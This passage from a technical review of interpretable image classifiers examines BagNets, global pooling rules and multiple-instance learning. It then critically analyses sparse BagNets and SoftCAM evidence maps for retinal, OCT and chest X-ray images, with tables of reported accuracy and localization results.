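The BagNets' patches can cross the seams between pieces, but the BagNets' low scores show that the seams contain little useful information. DINOv2 and SigLIP must combine information across pieces to score so well. ResNet-50's low score is harder to interpret, because the pictures are generated paintings in black on grey, and a network trained on photographs might fail on them for other reasons. Accuracy on ImageNet doesn't predict the result either, since the two ViT-B/16 networks have nearly the same accuracy there (76.4% and 75.0%) but score differently here.

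Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measure interactions directly. They divide an image into patches and write v(S) for the network's output when only the patches in the set S are visible. The interaction between patches i and j, given S, is

[v(S with i and j) − v(S with j)] − [v(S with i) − v(S)]

This is how much the effect of patch i changes when patch j is also visible. It is zero for every pair and every S if the output is additive over patches. In a BagNet, it is zero for patches more than q pixels apart.

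Any network's output splits exactly into a baseline, the effect of each patch on its own, and a weighted sum of these interactions. For example, suppose a network's dog score is 1 if an ear and a muzzle are both visible and 0 otherwise. The baseline and the separate effects are all 0, and the interaction between ear and muzzle accounts for the whole score.

Deng and colleagues found that in VGG-16, several ResNets and several vision transformers, interactions between patches were strongest when very few or nearly all of the other patches were visible, and weaker in between. But they scaled each network's interactions by their own average, so the results show which interactions are relatively strong in a network, not how much of its score comes from interactions rather than separate effects. We would need to know that share to judge how wrong an additive reading of ResNet-50 is.

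### Inside the patch

Jang compares BagNets to generalized additive models, which add up a separate, possibly nonlinear, function of each input. In the rent model, the function for floor area could be a curve instead of a straight line, and you could still plot it to see the effect of ten extra square metres. A BagNet has the same form, with patches as its inputs, but its function can't be plotted this way because a 33×33 colour patch consists of 3,267 numbers.

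That function is itself a deep network, with about as many layers as ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only to describe how a model combines evidence from its patches. A bag of visual words is a little easier to interpret, because its 1,000 weights fit in a table and each belongs to one visual word. Brendel and Bethge considered adding such a vocabulary to BagNets but saw no benefit for interpretability. They expected BagNets to help with medical images, and researchers have since developed them further for that use.

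In the tench photographs, the heatmap gives the exact amount that a patch with fingers adds to the score. People identified the fingers by looking at the patches, but the network may be responding to skin colour, parallel edges, the green behind the fingers or some combination. Editing the patch could test this, but the additivity equation does not apply within a patch, so the effects of separate edits need not add up.

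## Equal weights, unequal influence and other pooling rules

Global average pooling gives every cell equal weight, which on a 7×7 grid is 1/49 for every image. A cell's influence on the class score also depends on its local score sᵢ, because cell i contributes sᵢ/49, and sᵢ can be any number, positive or negative.

Suppose a small dog gives two cells a local "dog" score of 20, and the other 47 cells score 0. The class score for "dog" is 40/49, or about 0.8. If those 47 cells show a field and each has a local "hay" score of 1, the class score for "hay" is 47/49, or about 0.96, and the network predicts "hay".

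In another photograph, 48 cells have a local "dog" score of 4 and a "cat" score of 0. The remaining cell scores 200 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The average is 200/49 ≈ 4.08 for "cat" and 192/49 ≈ 3.92 for "dog", so one cell outweighs moderate evidence everywhere else.

### Small objects and extreme scores

If an object fills k of n cells, each with a local score of s, and the rest score 0, the class score is ks/n. A dog that fills two cells needs local scores ten times as high as a dog that fills 20 to get the same class score. Adding more surroundings increases n and lowers the score further. On a 14×14 grid, two cells with local scores of 20 would give "dog" a class score of only 40/196, or about 0.2.

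According to Karjauv, this dilution is why a network misclassifies many ImageNet-A photographs even though some cell gives the right class the highest score.

Equal weights do not limit one region's influence on the result, because each fixed weight multiplies a score that has no upper limit. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) calls the mean an insecure way to combine local features because one abnormally large value can dominate it.

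Averaging local probabilities instead of local scores limits each cell's influence. A probability is at most 1, so no cell can change the average by more than 1/49, or about 0.02. This protects against extreme values but makes dilution harder to overcome, because the small dog's two cells can contribute at most 2/49, or about 0.04, however clearly they show a dog.

### An image as a set of cells

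One early application of multiple-instance learning, where labels belong to whole sets of items, was drug design. A molecule can take several shapes, and it works as a drug if at least one of them binds to the target. The data show which molecules work but not which shape is responsible. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, write the standard assumption as

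Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

where yᵢ is 1 if item i is positive and 0 if it is not. One positive item makes the whole set positive.

Karjauv points out that GAP with a linear head is mathematically a multiple-instance model that treats an image as a set of cells and averages them. Taking the mean assumes that the label depends on the average amount of evidence across the cells, so cells without any evidence dilute the rest.

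Ignoring the order of the cells does not by itself favour the mean. Ilse and colleagues cite a theorem that every permutation-invariant score of a set has the form

S = g(f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ))

for some functions f and g. GAP with a linear head is the special case in which g is linear, and many other rules fit the formula.

Ilse and colleagues call the mean "definitely a bad" way to combine the scores of items, but think it can work for combining their vectors. By the averaging identity, the two procedures are the same with a linear head and raw scores, but their item scores are probabilities between 0 and 1. Averaging the vectors before the last layer was more accurate than averaging the probabilities, with 74.1% versus 67.2% on 58 microscope images of breast tissue and 86.0% versus 77.2% on 100 images of colon tissue. These results fit the effect of capping each patch's score at 1,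 which prevents a few clearly cancerous patches from making up for many healthy ones.

### When the mean suits the task

The mean works well when the evidence is spread over most of the image, as in a photograph of a brick wall. Some diseases are like this too. Cheplygina, Sørensen and colleagues (2017), in *Classification of COPD with Multiple Instance Learning*, tried to recognize chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the texture of 50 randomly placed regions in each lung scan. They compared averaging with the noisy-or rule, which computes the probability that at least one region is diseased:

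p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. With the same type of region classifier, noisy-or reached 0.607 and averaging the regions' odds reached 0.758. The best method averaged the regions' feature vectors and classified the average, reaching 0.776.

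One weakness of noisy-or is that small errors accumulate. If each of 50 healthy regions is assigned a 10% probability of disease, noisy-or gives the scan a probability of 99.5%. Cheplygina and colleagues also conclude that the disease is diffuse and every region is informative, because even the healthier-looking regions of a diseased lung differ from those of a healthy lung.

Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, treated each brain scan as a set of slices. Averaging the slices matched or beat more complex methods on four of six tasks with moderate amounts of data. On two datasets of at least 10,000 scans, the newer attention methods raised the AUC by no more than 0.025 and took 25 times as long to train. The signs of Alzheimer's disease are probably spread over many slices. Brain haemorrhages are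 confined to one area, but they still covered an average of 12 adjacent slices in scans of 20 to 60, so averaging diluted their signal only mildly.

This is partly because the alternatives were weak. Harvey and colleagues also built a partly artificial dataset for which they could calculate the best possible classifier, and the recent methods did substantially worse than that classifier even with a lot of data.

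The mean is a poor choice for detecting a single small lesion. Some of the lymph node slides in the Camelyon16 dataset contain breast cancer that has spread to the node, often covering less than 1% of the slide. *Quantitative Evaluation of Multiple Instance Learning Reliability For WSIs Classification* (Keshvarikhojasteh, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.58 for the mean on these slides, little better than guessing, and 0.85 for a standard attention method. On CATCH, a set of slides of seven kinds of dog skin tumour, the mean reached 0.98.

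Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019), in *Needles in Haystacks*, varied the size of the target. Their networks, based on BagNets, had to decide whether an image contained a handwritten 3 among other digits. The 3 took up between 19.1% and 0.075% of the image. All the pooling rules did about equally well when the 3 was relatively large, and max pooling did best when it was small. But mean and attention pooling did best on tissue images with very small lesions. Pawlowski and colleagues caution that this dataset had few distinct lesions, and accuracy on the smallest ones was poor.

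Training can partly overcome dilution. In a similar task, Ilse and colleagues labelled a set of digits positive if it contained a 9. The network that averaged vectors eventually matched the others, but it needed more training examples than the one with max pooling. A network can learn to give nines very high scores and other digits scores near zero. This works only because local scores have no upper limit, which also lets one extreme cell dominate.

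### Max, top-k, log-sum-exp and attention

The four-cell example, with local "dog" scores of 4, 0, −2 and 2, shows how other pooling rules behave. In the last two columns, the top right score rises from 0 to 3. Under an additive rule, this increase changes the pooled score by the same amount whether the top left score is 4 or 0.

| Rule | Formula | Class score | Change if top left is 4 | Change if top left is 0 |
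|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n | 1 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Max | the largest sᵢ | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Top-k, with k = 2 | the mean of the k largest sᵢ | 3 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Log-sum-exp | log(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ) | 4.15 | +0.26 | +1.10 |
| Attention | a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ | 3.69 | −0.12 | +1.09 |

All five rules ignore the order of the cells, as long as attention computes its weights from the cells' vectors and not their positions. They are therefore all shift invariant when the layers before them are equivariant, but only the mean is additive.

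Max pooling removes dilution, so the two-cell dog would score 20 on a grid of any size. But a single extreme cell can determine the whole score, which makes max pooling even more fragile than the mean. Top-k pooling is a compromise that averages the k highest cells. With k = 5, the two-cell dog would score 40/5 = 8.

Log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore (2021) derive it in *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* from the idea that an image shows a cat if there is a cat in one place or another. The score is not additive, but its exponential is a sum with one term per cell. In the example, e^4.15 is about 63.1, the sum of 54.6, 1, 0.1 and 7.4. Softmax uses these exponentials, so each cell adds a separate amount to a class's total before softmax divides by the sum over all classes.

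The result of log-sum-exp grows with the number of cells, so Lowe and colleagues subtract log n, which lowers the score in the example to 2.76. They also add a temperature t:

score = t · log[(e^(s₁/t) + … + e^(sₙ/t))/n]

The score is close to the maximum at low temperatures and close to the mean at high ones. In the example, it is 3.86 at t = 0.1 and 1.25 at t = 10.

The rules also differ in how they divide a training adjustment among the cells. If a training step is meant to raise the "dog" score, max pooling sends the whole adjustment to the top left cell, the mean sends a quarter to each cell, and log-sum-exp divides it in the proportions 0.86, 0.02, 0.00 and 0.12.

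The effect on accuracy was small for ordinary photographs. Over 30 training runs on CIFAR-10, Lowe and colleagues' network had an average error of 5.26% with the mean and 4.98% with a learned temperature. On CIFAR-100, the error was 22.16% with the mean and 21.55% with a learned temperature. Fixing the temperature at 1 gave an error of 22.31%, slightly worse than the mean.

### Why attention is a weighted sum but not a linear model

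Attention pooling gives each cell its own weight. In the version by Ilse and colleagues, a small network computes a number uᵢ from each cell's vector, and softmax turns these numbers into weights that sum to 1:

aᵢ = e^uᵢ / (e^u₁ + … + e^uₙ)

For simplicity, the table uses the local scores as the uᵢ. The weights are then 0.865, 0.016, 0.002 and 0.117, and the class score is 3.69. The top left cell's term in this sum is 0.865 × 4 = 3.46.

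The weights depend on the cell scores, so this pooling rule is not linear, although it looks like a linear model with unequal weights. Setting the top left score to 0 lowers the class score by 2.17, to 1.52. If the weights were fixed, the drop would be 3.46. The weights have to sum to 1, so the weight that the top left cell loses goes to the other cells. The weight of the bottom right cell rises from 0.117 to 0.776, although nothing in that cell has changed.

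In the table, raising the top right score from 0 to 3 lowers the class score by 0.12, because this shifts weight to that cell from the top left cell, which has a higher score.

In a linear model, the weights are fixed before the input arrives. If the rent model worked like attention, the value of a balcony would depend on the flat's floor area and all its other features. The model could still list amounts that add up to a flat's rent, but the list would not show what the rent would be without the balcony.

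People often read the weights alone as a map of what mattered. Ilse and colleagues show examples where this works well, such as a set of 13 digits in which the network gave high weights to all the nines. Harvey and colleagues tested this reading on 21,744 brain scans with labels for each slice. None of the three attention methods they tested found the slices with bleeding better than a fixed bell curve centred on the middle of the scan, which ignores the image.

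When there are several classes, a single set of weights also has to work for all of them. *A deep multiple instance learning approach based on coarse labels* (2025), a paper on land-cover mapping, gives each class its own attention layer.

### Additive multiple-instance learning

Digital pathology slides can have billions of pixels, so researchers usually cut them into patches and compute a vector for each patch separately. If the patches do not overlap, each vector depends only on its own patch. Cutting up the slide thus provides the locality that BagNets get from small receptive fields.

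A typical attention model then computes

score = ψ(a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ)

where ψ is a small nonlinear network. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, list several reasons not to read the weights aᵢ as contributions. A weight has no sign, so a patch that argues strongly against cancer can get a high weight. It is not specific to a class. And it does not reflect how ψ combines patches, so a patch with a low weight can still matter a lot, as *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) also notes.

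Their solution is to apply ψ to each weighted patch and then add up the results:

score = ψ(a₁h₁) + … + ψ(aₙhₙ)

Each term is a signed contribution to one class, and the terms add up exactly to the class score. However, the model can no longer combine features from different patches in ψ. If ψ is the earlier nonlinear head, which takes the smaller of an ear channel and a muzzle channel, then an ear in one patch and a muzzle in another score 1 in the usual model but 0 in the additive one.

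Javed and colleagues found that this restriction caused no practical loss in AUC on Camelyon16 or on two tasks of telling apart subtypes of lung and kidney cancer. TransMIL is a transformer that lets patches exchange information.

| Model | Camelyon16 | Lung | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.707 | 0.925 | 0.980 |
| Mean, additive | 0.687 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
| Attention | 0.750 | 0.946 | 0.978 |
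| Attention, additive | 0.846 | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| TransMIL | 0.775 | 0.932 | 0.983 |
| TransMIL, additive | 0.844 | 0.934 | 0.986 |

The two large gains are on Camelyon16, which has only 267 training slides. Javed and colleagues suspect that the restriction reduces overfitting. They give no error bars, so the small differences in the other columns mean little.

The additive maps also helped explain errors. In one healthy slide that the model classified as malignant, the attention map did not show why, but the additive map showed that the error came from germinal centres, normal structures in lymph nodes where immune cells multiply. The same pattern appeared in several other slides.

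Javed and colleagues state that each patch's term is proportional to its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a player's effect over every order in which the players could join. This requires the attention weights to stay fixed when patches are added or removed. If the model recomputes them, a patch's term can differ from the effect of removing it. In the four-cell attention example, which is an additive model with a linear ψ, the term was 3.46 and the effect of removal was 2.17. In the additive version of TransMIL, each patch's vector also depends on the other patches. Of the three additive models in the table, only the one with the mean has terms that are independent for a given number of patches, and it did worst on Camelyon16.

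### How the pooling rule changes the map

On Camelyon16, Javed and colleagues compared the additive and attention maps from the same model with a pathologist's outlines of the tumours. They measured the agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every tumour patch scores higher than every healthy one. The additive map scored 0.42 and the attention map 0.36.

Keshvarikhojasteh found the opposite on the same slides. In an additive attention model, the patch scores reached 0.48 and the attention weights 0.62. The two studies used different networks to compute the patch vectors, and Keshvarikhojasteh kept the network frozen while Javed and colleagues trained theirs, so it is unclear which kind of map generally locates tumours better. A map that matches the outlines less well may still correctly show what the model used.

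Keshvarikhojasteh's results for simpler rules show how far classifying a slide and locating the tumour can come apart:

| Rule | Classifying slides (AUC) | Locating the tumour (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of patch scores | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Attention | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Max of each channel | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The mean-pooling model ranks the patches within a slide best but barely distinguishes slides with cancer from those without, probably because a few high scores hardly change an average over a thousand or more patches. Max pooling's low AUPRC is partly due to the choice of map, which records the patches that supplied the maxima. Another max-pooling model, which took the maximum of the patch scores and used those scores as its map, had an AUPRC of 0.55.

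Körschens, Bodesheim and Denzler (2022), in *Beyond Global Average Pooling*, trained ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs with three pooling rules and compared the resulting class activation maps. They scored how well boxes drawn from the maps matched the true boxes on the bird photographs of CUB, and how well the maps matched the objects' outlines on OpenImages.

| Rule | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
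| Mean | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Max | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| Log-sum-exp | 43.1 | 61.8 |

Körschens and colleagues attribute this to how each rule affects training. With the mean, every cell that responds to the class raises the score, so neighbouring cells, which depend on much the same pixels, learn to respond together and the map becomes blurry. Max pooling needs only one strong response, so the map shrinks to the most distinctive part. The blur helps with bird species, which often differ only in small details, because it covers more of the bird. In OpenImages the whole object is usually distinctive, and the blur spreads past its edges.

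Hiding random squares of the training images forces a network to use more of the object. On CUB, this raised the score for max pooling from 51.0 to 55.7, but the score for the mean only from 62.2 to 62.7. Adding a feature pyramid as well, which combines coarse and fine grids, raised the score for max pooling to 66.1, the best result on CUB.

The maps on OpenImages are better, but Körschens and colleagues pool each channel before the linear head, so with max or log-sum-exp pooling the class score no longer equals the average of the local scores.

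## Training the evidence map: sparse BagNets and SoftCAM in medical imaging

The pooling rule affects an evidence map indirectly, through training. A research group in Tübingen, Germany, shapes the map directly by adding a penalty on its values to the training loss. The group started with BagNets, where each cell of the map depends on one small image patch, and later used ResNet-50 and VGG-16. All the applications are medical, and most concern the retina.

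### The loss and its two penalties

These networks end in a convolutional layer with one 1×1 filter per class, which produces one evidence map per class. The average of each map is the class score. Training minimizes

loss = −log p(correct class) + λ₁ Σ |A| + λ₂ Σ A²

where A runs over every value in every class's map. The first term is the standard classification loss. The second is the lasso penalty and the third the ridge penalty, with strengths λ₁ and λ₂. (Djoumessi and Berens print the ridge term without the square. For single numbers that would make it the same as the lasso, so the square is probably missing by mistake.)

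The classification loss depends only on each map's average, so it is the same for all of the following maps. The first is the "dog" map from the four-cell example.

| Map | Class score | Lasso: sum of absolute values | Ridge: sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, −2, 2 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The ridge penalty favours evidence spread thinly over many cells. The lasso penalty is the same for the concentrated map and the even one, and is higher only for the map whose positive and negative values partly cancel. In practice the lasso still produces sparse maps, with most values at or near zero. This is probably because healthy tissue appears in both healthy and diseased eyes. If it had positive values for "disease", a healthy eye would need negative values elsewhere to offset them, which would increase the lasso penalty. The lasso also pushes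 every value towards zero with the same force, however small the value is, while the ridge penalty's push weakens as the value shrinks.

The ridge and lasso penalties both make single-class maps less ambiguous, because adding the same amount to every class can change the penalty even though it doesn't change the probabilities. If two classes differ by 6 at some cell, the ridge penalty is lowest when their values are 3 and −3. The lasso penalty has the same minimum, 6, for every split from (6, 0) to (0, −6), so it limits the possible values but doesn't determine them uniquely.

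### Sparse BagNets for diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Its early signs, such as bulges in the vessels and spots of bleeding, are tiny, so detecting it suits a network that works on small patches. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, trained BagNets with 33-pixel patches on retinal photographs of 512×512 pixels. Each photograph was labelled with a grade from 0 (healthy) to 4, but not with the locations of lesions. The task was to separate grades 2 to 4, which call for a referral, from grades 0 and 1.

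| Network | Accuracy | AUC | Share of referable cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 0.960 | 81.0% |
| BagNet, no penalty | 93.6% | 0.957 | 77.9% |
| BagNet, lasso | 92.8% | 0.937 | 75.0% |

About 88% of the photographs had grades 0 or 1, so a program that never referred anyone would have been about 88% accurate. The last column therefore shows more clearly than accuracy how much the small patches and the penalty reduce performance.

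In return, the maps became much more precise. An ophthalmologist marked the lesions on 15 test photographs. The share of patches with positive evidence that contained a marked lesion rose from 21.9% without the lasso penalty to 79.1% with it. Both BagNets are exactly additive over the same kind of patch, so additivity can't explain the difference. When the ophthalmologist looked again at the apparent false alarms, she judged that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed. This second look was not blind, because she was rechecking patches that the network had highlighted.

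The penalty seems to have made classification worse when the task was to predict all five grades. Overall accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%, but the sparse BagNet classified no grade 3 (severe disease) cases correctly and assigned 95% of them to grade 2. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the architecture isn't suited to the larger lesions of the severe grades. But patch size alone can't be the reason, because the BagNet without a penalty had the same patch size and got 52% of the grade 3 cases right.

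In 2024 the group added prototypes, which are learned vectors that stand for typical image parts. An evidence map shows where the evidence is, and a prototype adds an example of what it looks like. *This actually looks like that*, by Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, introduces Proto-BagNet, which compares every patch with ten prototypes, five per class, and is trained with a lasso penalty on the similarity maps. It detects drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans made by optical coherence tomography (OCT). On 498 test scans it was 96.8% accurate, compared with 98.8% for a BagNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50. Of the five patches most similar to each disease prototype, 84% on average contained drusen that an ophthalmologist had marked.

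Djoumessi and colleagues also blacked out everything except the best-matching patches, and the AUC hardly changed (0.9918 before, 0.9916 after). This is strong evidence that the network relies on the patches it displays. But the class score comes from the average of each prototype's five best matches, so unlike a plain BagNet's, it isn't additive over all patches.

### Do the maps help doctors?

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested sparse BagNet maps with six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study. The doctors decided whether retinal photographs showed any diabetic retinopathy, including the mild form that is hardest to see. They did this without help, then with the network's prediction and confidence, and then with the prediction, confidence and up to 12 boxes around the patches with the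 most evidence.

Each task had 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose them so that the network was right on 75% of them, below its usual 90.6%.

| Help given | Accuracy | Accuracy on mild disease | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| Prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
| Prediction, confidence and boxes | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

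Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction, which brought the doctors up to about the network's own level. The boxes added another 2.8 points overall and 11.6 on mild disease, but even the larger of these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The clear benefit of the boxes was speed. They cut the time per photograph by about a quarter, presumably because the doctors knew where to look. (The introduction to the study gives a 17.5% improvement for mild disease. That figure is the overall gain in percentage points, and the gain for mild disease was 25 points.)

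The study doesn't report randomizing the order of the three tasks, so practice may have contributed to the faster times. Practice is unlikely to explain all of the speedup, since the doctors were no faster on the second task than on the first. A more important limitation is that the doctors saw no boxes from another explanation method. The results support showing doctors well-placed boxes, but they don't establish that the boxes must come from an additive model.

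Marked lesions provide separate evidence that the sparse BagNet places its boxes well. On photographs with these annotations, 94.1% of its boxes contained a marked lesion, compared with 65.6% of boxes from Guided Backpropagation on a ResNet-50. Guided Backpropagation traces a class score back to the pixels and keeps only positive signals along the way. On five outside datasets, the BagNet's figure ranged from 65.6% to 96.5%, while Guided Backpropagation's never exceeded 33.6%.

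The network's help had no detectable effect on the doctors' accuracy on photographs that the network got wrong. Djoumessi and colleagues take this as a sign that its errors did not mislead the doctors. But with only 15 such photographs and six doctors in each task, the study could easily have missed moderate harm.

### SoftCAM on three kinds of medical image

SoftCAM, by Djoumessi and Berens, applies the same method to ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which are not limited to small patches. They trained both networks on retinal photographs, OCT scans and chest X-rays. The table gives the accuracy in classifying images as healthy or diseased.

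| Network | Retinal photographs | OCT scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-50 with SoftCAM, no penalty | 89.9% | 99.4% | 94.2% |
| ResNet-50 with SoftCAM, lasso | 89.5% | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| VGG-16 with SoftCAM, no penalty | 91.5% | 99.4% | 95.7% |
| VGG-16 with SoftCAM, lasso | 91.1% | 98.8% | 95.3% |

The change therefore lowered accuracy by at most two points. The largest drop was for VGG-16 with the lasso, in classifying OCT scans into four diagnoses.

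To test the maps, Djoumessi and Berens cut each image into 33-pixel squares and ranked them by their values in the map. The localization score is the share of the top 15 squares that overlap with an expert's annotation. For the removal score, they covered the top squares one after another and tracked how much of the network's confidence remained, so a lower score means that the squares mattered more to the network. They compared SoftCAM with five methods applied to the unmodified networks. Among these was Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. These are some of the results for ResNet-50, with localization first and removal second:

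| Method | Retinal photographs | OCT scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 / 0.75 | 0.15 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.38 / 0.69 | 0.36 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.82 | 0.56 / 0.98 |
| SoftCAM, no penalty | 0.40 / 0.79 | 0.46 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.95 |
| SoftCAM, lasso | 0.52 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.95 |

The lasso maps matched the experts' annotations best on all three datasets, and by a wide margin on OCT scans. However, each of the five comparison methods has the same OCT localization score, to two decimals, for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of scores may have been copied by mistake.

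In the removal test on retinal photographs, Guided Backpropagation did best, Integrated Gradients came second, and the two SoftCAM versions came last of the seven methods. With VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation again had the best (lowest) score on these photographs, at 0.72, against 0.73 for SoftCAM without a penalty and 0.78 with the lasso. It was also narrowly the best on OCT scans.

So the map that agreed best with the experts on retinal photographs was nearly the worst at finding the squares that ResNet-50 depended on. The two tests measure different things, since a network may use something that experts don't mark, or a lesion they overlooked. The removal result counts less against SoftCAM than it seems to, because a cell's share of the class score differs from the effect of deleting the pixels beneath it. But a map can evidently add up exactly to the score and still be worse than a gradient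 method at predicting the effect of covering part of the image.

The removal test also compares different networks, because each SoftCAM map comes from a network trained to produce it. If a network has learned to rely on a few small regions, its confidence will drop quickly when those regions are removed. Some of the lasso's lead on OCT scans may reflect this change in the network rather than a better explanation method.

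### What changes in ResNet-50

Djoumessi and Berens say that SoftCAM makes standard CNNs "inherently interpretable", but it is hard to see what it changes in ResNet-50 without a penalty, since it only reverses the order of the average and the linear layer. With the same weights, both designs give the same class scores and training gradients. If they started from the same weights and saw the same sequence of images, they would become the same network, apart from rounding. The 1.1-point difference on chest X-rays must therefore come from chance or from some other difference in the set-up.

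The group's later work confirms this. In *TTE-CAM*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) took trained ResNet-50s and moved the linear layer's weights into a 1×1 convolution, without further training. Accuracy was 89.9% on retinal photographs and 95.3% on chest X-rays, the same as for the unmodified networks in the SoftCAM study. They describe the resulting maps as "identical to CAM", and the removal scores agree to three decimals.

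Yet Djoumessi and Berens also call methods applied after training, including CAM, inherently unfaithful, and call their own maps faithful. Both claims can't be right when the maps are identical and the networks compute the same function. If the built-in map is faithful, so was the CAM of the original ResNet-50. The rearrangement does have practical advantages, since one pass yields the maps for all classes without separate explanation software. Djoumessi and Berens themselves describe these advantages, rather than better localization, as their contribution.

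Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, likewise note that standard CNNs can already be rewritten as self-explainable models. They add that the resulting prototypes do not represent the data accurately, and they replace the final linear layer to fix this.

The penalty does change ResNet-50. A second pair of measurements on the chest X-rays, precision and coverage, separates its effect from that of the new head. Precision is the share of a map's positive values that lie inside the experts' boxes around the pneumonia, and coverage is how strongly the map fills those boxes.

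| Method | ResNet-50: precision | ResNet-50: coverage | VGG-16: precision | VGG-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the original network | 0.525 | 0.252 | 0.373 | 0.260 |
| SoftCAM, no penalty | 0.526 | 0.251 | 0.461 | 0.355 |
| SoftCAM, lasso | 0.654 | 0.182 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| SoftCAM, ridge | 0.440 | 0.316 | 0.412 | 0.396 |

On ResNet-50, the new head without a penalty scores almost exactly the same as Grad-CAM on the original network, as the algebra implies. Adding the lasso penalty raises precision and lowers coverage. The ridge penalty does the opposite, which is consistent with its tendency to spread evidence over many cells. A hospital that worries most about missing part of a pneumonia might choose the ridge, but on ResNet-50 it would gain little over existing methods, because ScoreCAM had a coverage of 0.318 and a higher precision of 0.470 without retraining.

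The lasso doesn't require the new head either, because a programmer could leave the average where it is, compute the local scores separately during training and penalize those.

### Why VGG-16 is different

In VGG-16, the new head raises precision from 0.373 to 0.461 and coverage from 0.260 to 0.355, even without a penalty. This is because the original VGG-16 flattens its grid and passes it through three fully connected layers with ReLU in between, so its class score can't be split exactly into contributions from each cell.

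SoftCAM replaces the three layers with 1×1 convolutions. If ψ is the small nonlinear network that these form, the class score becomes

score = [ψ(h₁) + ψ(h₂) + … + ψ(hₙ)]/n

This is additive over cells but not linear in the features. It has the same form as additive multiple-instance learning without the attention weights, so the head can no longer combine features from different cells.

Djoumessi and Berens write that replacing a fully connected layer in this way preserves the number of parameters. That is true of ResNet-50's head, but it can't be true of VGG-16's first fully connected layer if that layer takes the flattened grid as input. The layer has about 103 million weights, while a 1×1 convolution from 512 channels to 4,096 has about 2 million. Because of this mismatch, the old weights don't fit into the new head, and TTE-CAM excludes VGG. For VGG-16, SoftCAM therefore builds a different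 classifier, which has to be trained and is additive over cells, as the original was not. On these three datasets, the change didn't reduce accuracy before the penalty was added, which suggests that combining distant cells in the head contributed little to VGG-16's accuracy.

### The penalty does not narrow the receptive field

SoftCAM keeps the convolutional layers of the original networks and therefore their large receptive fields. Djoumessi and Berens mention these as a reason the maps are coarse, with 16×16 cells for a 512-pixel image. The more serious consequence is that a high value at a cell may depend on pixels far from it.

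The lasso could even encourage this. In the first table, the maps 4, 0, −2, 2 and 4, 0, 0, 0 give the same class score, but the lasso penalty on the second is half as large. A network whose cells each take in the whole image could get from the first map to the second by gathering all the evidence in the top left cell before scoring it. The map would then show only one bright cell, although the score still depended on three parts of the image. A sparse BagNet can't gather evidence from outside a cell's 33-pixel patch, so a zero in its map means that the patch adds nothing to the class score.

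No experiment shows that trained SoftCAM networks gather evidence in this way, and their good localization on OCT scans suggests that high values mostly stay near the lesions. One could test this directly by altering the pixels outside a bright cell's square and measuring how much the cell's local score changes, with and without the lasso.

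## Whether a sum of contributions is an explanation

A classifier could cut a photograph into separate tiles, score each tile using only that tile's pixels, and average the scores. Its class score would then be a sum of independent regional contributions. Whether that makes the classifier interpretable depends on the fifth premise, that linear models are interpretable.

### What a linear model lets people do

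Draelos and Carin call regression "fully interpretable" and distinguish two explanations of a model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the global explanation, which is the same for every input. The products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ are the local explanation of one prediction. In the rent model, the price of 15 euros per square metre is part of the global explanation, and the 900 euros for the area of one flat are part of the local one. Without the balcony, the rent would be 200 euros lower and the other terms would stay the same.

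Like a BagNet, the tile classifier is additive, though it isn't linear in the pixels. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats linear models as a special case of additive models. The function for each tile is a deep network, so no short list of weights can serve as a global explanation. A local explanation is still possible, because replacing one tile changes the score by the same amount whatever the other tiles show.

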